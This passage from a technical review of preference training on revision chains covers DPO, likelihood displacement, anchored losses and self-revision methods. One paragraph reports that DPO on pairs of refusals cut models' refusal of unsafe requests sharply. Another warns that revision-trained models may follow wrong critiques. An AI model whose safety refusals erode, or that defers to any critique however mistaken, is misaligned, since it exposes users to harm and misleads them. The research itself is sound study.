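A partly repaired summary was nearly useless as a target for imitation but somewhat useful in a preference pair. DPO was also unreliable. Training with it on full edits left the summaries needing more work than before, and the researchers had to cut off answers that repeated themselves endlessly. Combining the losses greatly improved summaries but did not consistently improve emails. CH-Wang and colleagues also used both kinds of training, one after the other, so the combination may partly explain their result.

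### Adapting answers or selecting among them

CH-Wang and colleagues compare their method to evolution. In Lamarck's theory, animals adapt to their surroundings during their lives and pass the changes on to their offspring. In their method, an answer adapts to its critic, and fine-tuning passes the change on to the model's future answers. Ordinary preference training is closer to Darwin's theory, since people select the better of the existing answers. An answer that a person rewrites by hand corresponds to "intelligent design".

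Suppose an answer has five passages, and the model writes each one well 30% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be good in about one answer in 400. Someone choosing between two sampled answers will almost never see one that good, but a reviser that repairs the bad passages one by one can produce it in five steps or fewer. CH-Wang and colleagues write that the final version is often better than any answer sampled directly, though they don't report a measurement of this.

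Cayir and colleagues did make such a comparison. GPT-4 preferred the result of their revision process to the best of ten fresh answers by the same model 98.4% of the time. The two methods needed a similar number of calls, since the revision process took 3.4 rounds on average, with separate calls for feedback, revision and judgement. GPT-4's preferences as a judge probably explain part of this wide margin. The revision process also includes selection, because it discards revisions that the model doesn't prefer. CH-Wang and colleagues also selected, to a lesser degree, by throwing out chains that failed their structural check.

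Their experiment wasn't a strong test of selection, because people chose between only two answers. In *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025), a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's win rate against a version of GPT-4 from 12.6% to 22.4%, without any revision. So selection can work well when answers and judgements are easy to get. The case for adapting answers is strongest when each human judgement takes several minutes and a developer has only a few hundred of them.

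### How much two answers should differ

Huang and Goyal's main subject is the difference within a pair. They wanted a number that is high when two answers differ greatly in quality but little in anything else, and settled on the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_r) - 0.5}{\Delta_e + \Delta_p + 1}$$

Δ_r is how much higher a separate reward model scores the preferred answer than the other answer. Δ_e is the Levenshtein distance between the two answers in tokens, and Δ_p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The fraction divides the useful difference between the answers by their overall difference.

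They trained three small models with DPO on several kinds of pair. Across these datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests. The correlation was 0.49 on a second benchmark and only 0.20 on a third. Distance alone and reward margin alone each predicted the AlpacaEval results somewhat less well.

In the least successful pairs, the preferred answer always came from a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, and the rejected answer from a weaker one, Mistral 7B. These pairs had the lowest DCRM, and their preferred answers were worded very differently from the rejected ones but were only slightly better on average. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat learned from them to use more emojis, because Gemma used more than Mistral, and LLaMA's raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had seen similar harm from training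 on answers that a stronger model wrote from scratch.

DCRM rates a full rewrite about as highly as the single edits that make it up, even though each edit has a much shorter distance. The steps' reward leads add up to the lead of the full rewrite, just as their DPO margins do, and their edit distances also add up if the repairs don't overlap. Suppose there are four equal steps, each with a reward lead of 0.02 and a total distance of 30. Each step has a DCRM of about 0.00016. The full rewrite has a lead of 0.08 and a distance of 120, which gives about 0.00017. By this measure, both kinds of pair should be better than two separate answers with many irrelevant differences. CH-Wang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern.

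Choosing pairs by DCRM also improved training in some settings. With a pool of answers by Gemma and Mistral, it gave LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct an AlpacaEval score of 24.5, compared with 21.7 for choosing by reward margin alone. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gained only 0.6 points. When LLaMA-2 learned from its own answers, DCRM made no real difference, and leaving the edit distance out of the formula gave a better score. The answers in all these pairs were written separately and typically differed by hundreds of tokens, so the evidence doesn't extend to pairs that differ by two words.

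Huang and Goyal also removed the reward margin from the formula and chose the two most similar of LLaMA-2's own answers, still using the reward model to pick the better one. The AlpacaEval score fell from 22.4 to 14.8, not far above the model's 12.6 before any training. An unchecked chain in which many steps change the wording without improving the answer would supply much the same kind of pairs.

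## Training on nearly identical answers

Adjacent versions of an answer, which differ by one repair, are easy for a person to compare because they share nearly all their words. That overlap can also lead to problems with DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO on these pairs and report that it can cause "catastrophic degeneration".

### One changed word

In one pair of answers about Nacho Daddy, the only difference is a word in point 4, where the preferred answer describes the tacos as small and the rejected one as large. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it splits into terms for the shared beginning, the changed word and the shared ending. The figures below are invented but plausible for an answer of about 250 tokens.

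| Part of the answer | Preferred, before and after training | Rejected, before and after training | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | −48 → −49 | −48 → −49 | 0 |
| "small" or "large" | −1.0 → −0.5 | −0.8 → −8.3 | 8 |
| Shared ending | −50 → −55 | −52 → −59 | 2 |
| Whole answer | −99.0 → −104.5 | −100.8 → −116.3 | 10 |

The preferred answer is now about 245 times less probable than it was, even though the reward margin and the loss have both improved. With β = 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards has grown from 0 to 1, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313.

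The beginning adds nothing to the margin because its terms cancel, so they could fall by 1 or by 50 without changing the loss. The changed word supplies 80% of the margin, mostly because "large" has become so improbable. The ending supplies the rest because its words follow "small" in one answer and "large" in the other.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. Training lowers the loss, but the average log-probability of the preferred answers also falls. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so any probability the two answers lose must go to others. The displacement is benign if those others are about as good as the preferred answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

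### Why the shared ending falls

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyzed how one DPO update affects a pair of answers that differ by a single word in the middle. In their simplified model, the update doesn't change the probability of the words before the changed word, and it makes the preferred word more probable. It makes the identical words after the changed word less probable in the preferred answer if they fit the preferred word better than the rejected one.

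Suppose the ending concludes that the reviewer expects enough food for the price, and the model gives some word of this conclusion a probability of 90% after "small" and 80% after "large". DPO raises the word's probability after "small" and lowers it after "large". Changing a word's score affects its log-probability more at 80% than at 90%, so the downward push is about twice as strong (0.2 against 0.1). The two contexts are so alike that a push in one also changes the word's probability in the other, and the word becomes less probable in both.

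With these numbers, Yuan and colleagues' formula shows that the later word loses 0.02 for every 1 that "small" gains, assuming that "small" and "large" start out equally probable and that a single alternative takes the remaining probability at the later word. Fifty such words would cancel the gain. Words that are equally probable after "small" and "large", which should include most of the text about dining trends, lose nothing. The words at risk are therefore the ones that fit the repair, which is the opposite of the desired effect. An edit near the start of a long answer should also be riskier than one near the end, because more text follows it.

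The team tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The correct answer became more probable when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less probable when both continued with the word "sentiment". Its probability fell further with a longer shared ending.

For any pair, the change in the preferred answer after one small update is roughly proportional to

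$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. The product g_w · g_l is large when the two directions agree. If it exceeds the squared length of g_w, the preferred answer falls. Shared words make the directions agree more. But the expression is only an approximation, and it failed in the GPT-2 tests, where preferred answers with shared endings fell although the condition for a fall wasn't met. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation was too loose there.

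### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues produced likelihood displacement with one-word answers, so it doesn't require a long shared ending. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the preferred word's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

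| Model | Preferred word, rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% → 3% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% → 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% → 44% | no, yes, Yeah |

The change in the first row is harmless, since the model only switched to a lower-case "yes". In the third row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" began to answer "Yes".

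This happens because of how a model scores words. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector, and the word's score is the dot product of that vector with one that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two words share, and the score rises for any word whose vector points in the remaining direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −½). The difference is (0, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged, and raises "Yes" by ½.

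These results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that the probabilities of one-word answers moved in the intended directions. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that one update on a single pair raised the preferred answer's probability and lowered the other's. Part of the difference comes from the measurements. A word that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise, and the lowest probability during training isn't comparable with the probability after one update. That can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues report similar findings without the initial fine-tuning. The choice of words probably matters too, since "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, while "No" and "Never" are both negative.

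When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs together, the probability of many preferred answers fell. They attribute this to answers having related meanings, so that an update for one also changes the probability of others. The versions in a chain are closely related in this way because their text is nearly identical.

The most worrying result is that using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Two refusals are similar to each other, as "No" and "Never" are, and DPO lowered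 the probability of both, which left more for answers that complied.

### Similar in what sense?

If similar answers cause the problem, one would like to spot them before training. The measure that Razin and colleagues derived uses hidden embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents the text so far at each position. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and H_l the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

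$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score is the overlap between the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the overlap of the preferred answer's sum with itself. It has the same form as the expression for the preferred answer's change, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. Calculating the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

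To test the score, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The order of the groups by CHES matched their order by likelihood displacement. The team then ranked the pairs by edit distance, which earlier researchers had suspected as a cause of displacement, but this ranking did not predict it. The preferred answers became more probable in almost every group, including those with the smallest edit distances, and the few decreases were small.

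So a small edit distance doesn't in general make a pair dangerous, and it isn't enough reason to reject single-edit pairs. But the experiment doesn't show that single-edit pairs are safe either. UltraFeedback contains separate answers by different models, and when two of them are close, it is often because both are short. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints one such pair, in which the preferred and rejected answers are both the single word "Female." Training on this pair with DPO has no effect, because every term cancels. A 300-word answer with one repair has a similarly small edit distance relative to its length, but its two versions share a long text whose probability can fall during training.

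Under the formula, two identical answers have a CHES of exactly 0. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so an extra word in the rejected answer usually raises the score and an extra word in the preferred answer lowers it. By this reasoning, deleting "and variety" makes a riskier pair than adding two sentences about the toppings, and the steps of one chain could differ considerably in risk. This is a prediction, because nobody has calculated the score for such a chain.

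### What happened to DPO on chains

CH-Wang and colleagues mention likelihood displacement as one reason DPO can fail on similar answers. They don't give an example of the degenerate output, a failure rate or log-probabilities, so readers can't tell whether likelihood displacement was the cause in their case.

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows the symptoms more clearly, using short replies from language models that play a therapist in conversations with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer, the model should neither confirm it nor follow the child off the subject. GPT-4.1 made minimal edits that either fixed replies with this fault or added the fault to good replies, producing 912 training pairs. DPO didn't collapse here, and on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters it raised the share of replies without the fault from about 60% to between 79% and 87%. But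 it also changed the probability of the marker that ends a reply, and it changed the probabilities of the words shared by both replies in a pair more than the paper's own method did. Both changes coincided with repetition and overlong replies.

That marker is the last shared token of every pair. If DPO lowers the probability of shared endings, it may make the model less likely to stop, and a model that can't stop will soon repeat itself. This would plausibly explain how training on 1,303 nearly identical pairs led to degenerate text. The comparison is limited, though, because the replies were in Chinese and only about 13 to 17 characters long, and the two answers in a training pair were on average 37% similar by edit distance, so the edits were large relative to the text.

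An answer's probability can fall sharply because of a single token. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 under DPO, but the token that fell furthest in an answer typically fell by about 10, which alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less probable. This does little harm if the token is an unusual word with good alternatives, but it could do serious damage if the token is the marker that ends the answer.

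### Anchored preference optimization

The loss that CH-Wang and colleagues used instead belongs to anchored preference optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to control what happens to each answer as well as the difference between them. It has two main forms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

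Here r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. APO-zero raises r_w and lowers r_l. APO-down lowers both, but lowers r_l more. DPO doesn't fix the direction in which each reward moves. In the researchers' experiments, it behaved like APO-zero for the first few steps and like APO-down after that.

The strength of each push depends on the slope of σ, written δ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and shrinks as z moves away from 0 in either direction. Under APO-down the two downward pushes are

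$$\text{preferred: } \delta(r_w) - \delta(r_w - r_l) \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \delta(r_w - r_l)$$

Before training, both rewards are 0, so the push on the preferred answer is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the push on the rejected one is 0.25. APO-down therefore acts only on the rejected answer at first. As the rejected answer's reward falls, APO-down also pushes the preferred answer down, but more weakly, until the preferred answer's reward is half the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer's reward falls below this point, APO-down pushes it up.

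In the taco example, the rewards are −0.55 for the preferred answer and −1.55 for the rejected one. APO-zero would push the preferred answer's reward back up. APO-down would push it down slightly further, because −0.55 is still above half of −1.55. So APO-down, the loss that worked best on chains, does nothing to prevent the preferred answer from becoming less probable and only limits how far it can fall relative to the rejected answer.

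An intermediate version in a chain is the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the next. Adding up the pushes from all the adjacent pairs of a three-edit chain, before any training, gives the following totals (leaving out the factor β):

| Version | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, the draft | −½ | −¼ | −¼ |
| a1 | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
| a3 = a\* | +½ | +¼ | 0 |

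With DPO and APO-zero, the upward and downward pushes on each intermediate version's probability cancel out. APO-down lowers the probability of every version except the last, and even the last version's probability may fall, because that version shares most of its words with the others.

APO-down pushes down a0, a1 and a2. The first repair's new wording is in a1 and a2, while the fault it replaced is only in a0, so the earliest updates may favour the fault. The reverse holds for the third repair, since the fault is in all three versions and the repair is in none of them. The imbalance should shrink as the rewards move away from 0. It would hardly arise with about one pair per chain, which might help to explain why a sample of 277 adjacent pairs did nearly as well as all 1,303. All of this follows from the formula, and no experiment has tested it.

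### Why one dataset needs APO-down and another APO-zero

Training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions (CLAIR) with APO-zero raised the model's score by 7.65 points, but training on the same pairs with APO-down lowered it. The best saved version from APO-down scored 1.05 points below the untrained model, and the average across all saved versions was 5.22 points below. CH-Wang and colleagues also trained on revisions, but in their results APO-down beat APO-zero on every kind of revision pair.

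D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose using APO-zero when the preferred answers are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse. Their results fit this rule. GPT-4-turbo is a stronger model than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its revisions were worth making more probable. On pairs of answers that came mostly from weaker models, APO-down did best, with a gain of 2.70 points compared with 0.80 for APO-zero.

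Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised its own drafts, so a revision in the chains may improve on its draft without being better than what the model can already write, particularly since the model was first fine-tuned on the final versions. Raising the probability of a1 would also raise the probability of its remaining faults. Those faults can't fully explain why APO-down won, though, because it also won on full-rewrite pairs, whose preferred answers include every repair.

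There is also evidence against this explanation. CH-Wang and colleagues write that the final version is often better than anything the model produces directly. If so, APO-zero would be the right choice under the rule. The two projects also differ in other ways, such as the number of pairs (32,000 versus at most 1,303). And the losses were compared on validation data for which the paper gives no scores, so APO-down may have won narrowly. Nobody has tested whether the reviser determines which loss works better. One could test this by giving the same marked drafts to a stronger reviser and training on both sets of chains with both losses.

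### Protecting the preferred answer

A more direct repair is to penalise any fall in the preferred answer. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces DPO's margin with

$$r_w - r_l - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is 0 as long as the preferred answer is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. In the example, its log-probability had fallen by 5.5. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 1.1, which turns the margin of 1 into −0.1 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.744, higher than before training began. A simpler version adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. When Yuan and colleagues compared losses on summaries of Reddit posts, those with an explicit term of either kind consistently made the preferred answers more probable. But APO-down beat DPO-Positive, among other losses,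 on the chains, so keeping the preferred answer probable may not be enough, or may not be what matters most.

Yang and colleagues leave the preferred answer's reward unchanged and multiply the rejected answer's reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.75, the margin in the example shrinks from 1 to 0.61, so lowering the rejected answer's reward reduces the loss by less. If both answers' rewards fall to −1, the margin is still 0 in ordinary DPO, but it is −0.25 in this version, and the loss is higher than at the start. The drawback is that the model separates good answers from bad ones less sharply. In the researchers' theory, both effects depend on how much the two answers' gradients overlap. The overlap was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked, and they recommend a factor close to 1. A single-edit pair should have a large overlap and so benefit more than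 most, but the researchers didn't test any such pairs.

A third approach keeps the pair's total probability constant. Im and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives three possible answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. People prefer B to A. If DPO lowers A to 20% and B to 25%, C rises to 55% even though it never appears in the data. The researchers add a penalty that grows as the combined probability of A and B moves away from its original 70%, so that most of what A loses goes to B. They also adjust the probabilities for answer length, because those of long answers are otherwise too small and unstable to compare. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with ordinary pairs, the method raised AlpacaEval scores by more than 20% in relative terms.

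### Filtering, or using small differences another way

Another option is to remove the dangerous pairs before training. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss on the full data did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. This method is good if pairs are easy to collect. A 5% limit would leave only 65 of the 1,303 adjacent pairs, which people produced by spending several minutes on each pair of answers. It would also select the least similar pairs, although the chains were made to produce similar ones.

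The discarded pairs may still be useful with another kind of training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between an automatic rater's scores for the two answers. DPO did worse on pairs with close scores, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from those pairs helped. Two answers with close scores can have entirely different text, whereas a typical single edit probably changes both the score and the text only slightly. Fine-tuning Llama on the final versions of the chains also had almost no effect, so there is little reason to expect much from fine-tuning on the intermediate versions.

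For such pairs, *ComPO*, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replaces the preference loss with a test of small random changes to the model's parameters. It checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. A change that makes both answers less likely fails the test, even if it widens the gap between them. The researchers use ComPO for pairs whose two answers have similar probabilities under the model, and methods such as DPO for the rest.

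### Training on the changed words

The remedies so far treat each answer as a whole. When two answers differ by a single edit, a developer knows which words changed and can restrict the loss to those words.

Lai and colleagues give the changed words of the rejected answer more weight in the loss and its shared words less, but treat the preferred answer as in ordinary DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 92.3% of replies were without the fault, compared with 86.8% under DPO. The shared words may be worth keeping in the loss, because the probability of those that follow an edit depends on the edit.

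*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) ignores the shared words and adds a second loss to the comparison. It uses problems in mathematics, science, programming and the use of software tools that a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters had failed in all of 16 attempts. A larger model makes the smallest change that turns a failed attempt into a correct one. If the attempt is ABCD and the correction is AXCZ, the DPO term compares only X and Z with B and D. The second loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the smaller model's own correct answers. After each round, the smaller model tries the problems again and gets new corrections, so the pairs stay close to what it currently writes.

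The method aimed to teach a model hard problems without making it forget how to solve others. On a measure that combines the two goals, it beat both reinforcement learning and a standard form of learning from a stronger model in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It beat both of the other methods that train on corrections in seven of nine. When the researchers replaced the minimal corrections with reference solutions unrelated to the model's attempt, the model's score for retaining old abilities fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Edits of intermediate size gave intermediate results.

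This is the best evidence so far that nearly identical answers can be an advantage in training, if the loss suits them. But a program could check every correction in that study against a known answer. There is no such check for a correction that responds to a complaint about thin toppings, and a model trained with a loss concentrated on the changed words will learn a bad correction as efficiently as a good one.

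## Training a model to revise and correct itself

In most of the experiments so far, researchers used critiques and revisions to produce training data for a better first answer. The trained model answers questions without a draft or critique to work from. A developer can also teach the model to revise. Such a model might repair an answer when a user complains, or find and fix faults in its own draft before the user sees it.

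Using a model that writes a better first answer takes less compute than having it revise, because it writes one answer instead of at least two. Without outside help, revising also works only if the model can notice something that it got wrong while writing. This is plausible for some faults, since checking a finished sentence about variety against the restaurant review is easier than avoiding every unsupported word while writing. A model that can revise can also respond to requests that no first answer could have anticipated, as when someone who asked for a pasta recipe turns out to be vegan.

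### Five ways to use one chain

The example chain about Nacho Daddy has a draft (a0) and three repairs. The complaints are that the review doesn't mention variety (c1), that the point about toppings lacks depth (c2), and that the introduction to the dining trends is too wordy (c3). The table omits the question and the review because they belong in every prompt.

| Training example | Also in the prompt | Text to learn | What the model must do unaided |
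|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | – | a3 | Write a good answer at the first attempt |
| Revision from a critique | a0, c1 | a1 | Make the repair and leave the rest alone |
| Revision without a critique | a0 | a1 | Pick a fault and repair it |
| Critique and revision | a0 | c1, a1 | Find a fault, describe it and repair it |
| Whole chain | – | a0, c1, a1, c2, a2, c3, a3 | Write a draft, find and repair each fault, then stop |

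The three kinds of example that start from a0 can also start from a1 or a2, so the chain provides three examples of each kind. The final answer and the whole chain provide one example each.

Training on the whole chain teaches the model to write "and variety" as well as to remove it, because the draft is one of the targets. Developers can avoid this by keeping the draft in the context but leaving it out of the loss. The chain also contains only one point where the model should stop revising.

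Keeping the critiques carries a different risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that early methods dropped the critique and trained on the revised answer alone, while later ones kept it so that the model could learn how a correction follows from a comment. The researchers warn that such models may learn to follow every critique, even wrong ones. Improvement chains would encourage this, because the reviser obeys the annotator at every step. If a user wrongly insists that the reviewer never mentions a salad, the model should refuse to delete the point for that reason, but it won't learn to refuse from data in which the reviser always does what the critic asks.

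### Edits worked out by a program

*Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for training a model, without critiques, to turn a morally objectionable response into an acceptable one. Three existing datasets each supplied between 20,000 and 38,000 examples, which consisted of a situation, bad responses and good ones. A program used the same kind of table that gives the Levenshtein distance to list the single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn a bad response into a good one. The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) on texts that contained the bad response, the edits described in words, and the good response.

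Many different lists of edits can turn one text into another, and the team generated several for each pair of texts by varying the weight of each operation. If a replacement has a weight of 1, the same as an insertion or a deletion, the program replaces "small" with "large" in one operation. If it has a weight of 2, deleting one word and inserting the other has the same total weight.

After this training the model's responses fitted human values better but were often generic. The researchers therefore attached good responses to the wrong situations, as examples of what to avoid, and used reinforcement learning to favour responses that suited their context. People rated how much each edited response improved on the original, from 1 (not at all) to 7:

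| Method | Moral choices in short stories | Chatbot replies | Excuses for refusing a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.48 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| Edits, then reinforcement learning | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |

The comparison with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model, is uneven because only the smaller model had been trained on these datasets. The gap between the first two rows is better evidence that the edits helped.

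These operations are much smaller than the single edits in an improvement chain. Deleting "and variety" takes two operations, and after the first, the text reads "the quality variety of the nachos". The list also records how the bad response became the good one without explaining why the result is better.

### Two answers in one text

Ordinary comparisons can also provide text of this kind. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They put both answers into one sequence, with a label such as "Bad" before the worse and "Good" before the better, and trained the model to predict the answers but not the labels. In use, the prompt ends with the label for a good answer, and the model writes one straight away. Although the training text looks like a revision, the method trains the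 model to give a better first answer. The labels came from templates. The researchers mention open-ended human comments as a possibility but didn't use any.

People compared the resulting summaries with those of other methods for accuracy, coherence and coverage. On average across the three criteria, they preferred Chain of Hindsight to supervised fine-tuning by 44.0% to 28.2% and to reinforcement learning from human feedback by 45.3% to 30.8%; the rest were ties.

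When the two answers are similar, the model can predict the second mostly by copying the first. To reduce this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training. The problem would be far worse with neighbouring versions in a chain. If a1 is a0 without "and variety", a model that copies a0 will predict a 300-word answer correctly except at one place. Much of a reviser's job is to copy the parts that don't need changing, but copying teaches little to a model that has to write a good answer from scratch.

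### Critiques and revisions written by people

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) used a method they called Critique and Revise to collect the kind of data most directly useful for training a model to correct itself. Annotators at Amazon worked through 1,000 prompts, each with one answer. People had written about a quarter of the answers, and fairly weak models had written the rest. An annotator scored each answer from 1 to 5, described its good and bad points, and revised it. A second annotator reviewed the result.

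Under instructions similar to the rule for a single edit, the revision had to reflect every point in the critique and make no other changes. The paper's example breaks the second requirement. The question is why people store hydrogen peroxide in coloured bottles, and the original answer explains clumsily that it perishes in light and heat. The only request in the critique is for more on why proper storage matters. The revision rewrites everything, adds that the bottles are dark brown and block ultraviolet radiation, and lists the chemical's uses as a disinfectant, antiseptic and bleach. It is a much better answer, but the critique accounts for only part of the improvement, so a model trained on this example has to learn to make changes that nobody has explained.

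Because each record had a draft, a critique and a revision, the team could train models on different parts of it and compare their final answers to 486 prompts:

| Model trained on | Compared with a model trained on | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision | Revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Draft, critique and revision | Revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Draft, critique and revision | Draft and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

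Most of the advantage came from learning to write a draft and then improve it. Writing the critique in between added a little more. The revisions in the training data were the same for all three models, so better target texts can't explain the differences. But the models that revise write more text before their final answer, and that extra computation may itself help.

In the best-known result, a Falcon model with 40 billion parameters, trained on all 1,000 records, revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. The revisions had a win rate over the originals of 56.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 58.2% with human raters. With 80 questions, the standard error could be as much as 5.5 points, so one round of revision may have improved the answers very little. When the model revised its own revisions, the win rate with GPT-4 as the judge rose to 61.9% after the second round and 65.9% after the fifth.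 The revised answers were no better in coding, mathematics, estimation or writing, and the training data did not include the first three.

Jin and colleagues also tested fault-finding and repair separately, on 551 answers with known faults. ChatGPT rated the model's critiques 3.2 out of 5 for covering the fault, and its revisions 4.9 for carrying out a critique it was given. So the model could follow criticism much better than it could produce it. The 4.9 may be too high, since revisions made from deliberately vague critiques scored just as highly when judged against the detailed versions.

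### Replacing the human critics

A strong model can write a thousand careful revisions in a few hours, much faster than people can. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called *Self-Refinement Tuning*. Tulu2-7B wrote drafts, and GPT-4 Turbo listed each draft's weaknesses, suggested improvements, gave a score out of 10 and wrote a better version. The team used the 22,000 examples that remained after filtering to fine-tune Tulu2 models of three sizes to write the whole sequence of draft, feedback and revision. In a second stage, each trained model criticised and revised its own answers to new prompts. When it scored the revision above the draft, the team used the two as a full-rewrite pair for DPO.

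On AlpacaEval 2.0, the largest model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.6% to 20.2% after the first stage and 25.8% after the second. Its answers also became 73% longer, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The team also trained the 13-billion-parameter model with parts of the feedback removed from the data. Its win rate against the older GPT-3.5 was 88.7% with the full data, 85.5% without the list of weaknesses, 87.6% without the score and 83.6% without any feedback. Training on the revisions alone gave 84.2%. Including the drafts therefore did not help without the feedback, whereas Jin and colleagues found that drafts helped even without critiques.

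As in *Constitutional AI*, rounds of revision after the first added little. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions raised the average score from 5.42 for the drafts to 6.93 after one round, and the average stayed between 6.85 and 7.04 over the next three.

The second stage relies on the model's ability to judge its own work, which got worse during training. The smallest model's scores agreed with human preferences 74.4% of the time after the first stage and 68.2% after the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a related weakness in Gemini 3 Flash, which was worse at judging corrections to errors it couldn't fix without help. They showed it pairs of revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed a planted error. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error alone, and 72.2% when it would have needed the user's comment.

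### One mistake at a time

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, came closest to training on an improvement chain. Their method, TriPosT, works on problems with a known answer and several steps of reasoning:

1. A small model, LLaMA-7B, attempts a problem.
2. If the attempt is wrong, a script or a larger model finds the first mistaken step and explains it.
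3. Codex, a larger model, keeps everything before that step and rewrites the solution from there on.
4. The process repeats until the answer is right. If it never is, the program throws the attempt away.
5. The program cuts each history into single improvements, consisting of an attempt, the feedback and the next attempt. It mixes them with correct solutions, including attempts followed by a comment that the answer is correct.
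6. The small model trains on the mixture, with extra weight on the feedback and the improved attempt, and the next round begins.

Rewriting everything after the mistake fits the definition of a single edit, because in a calculation the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

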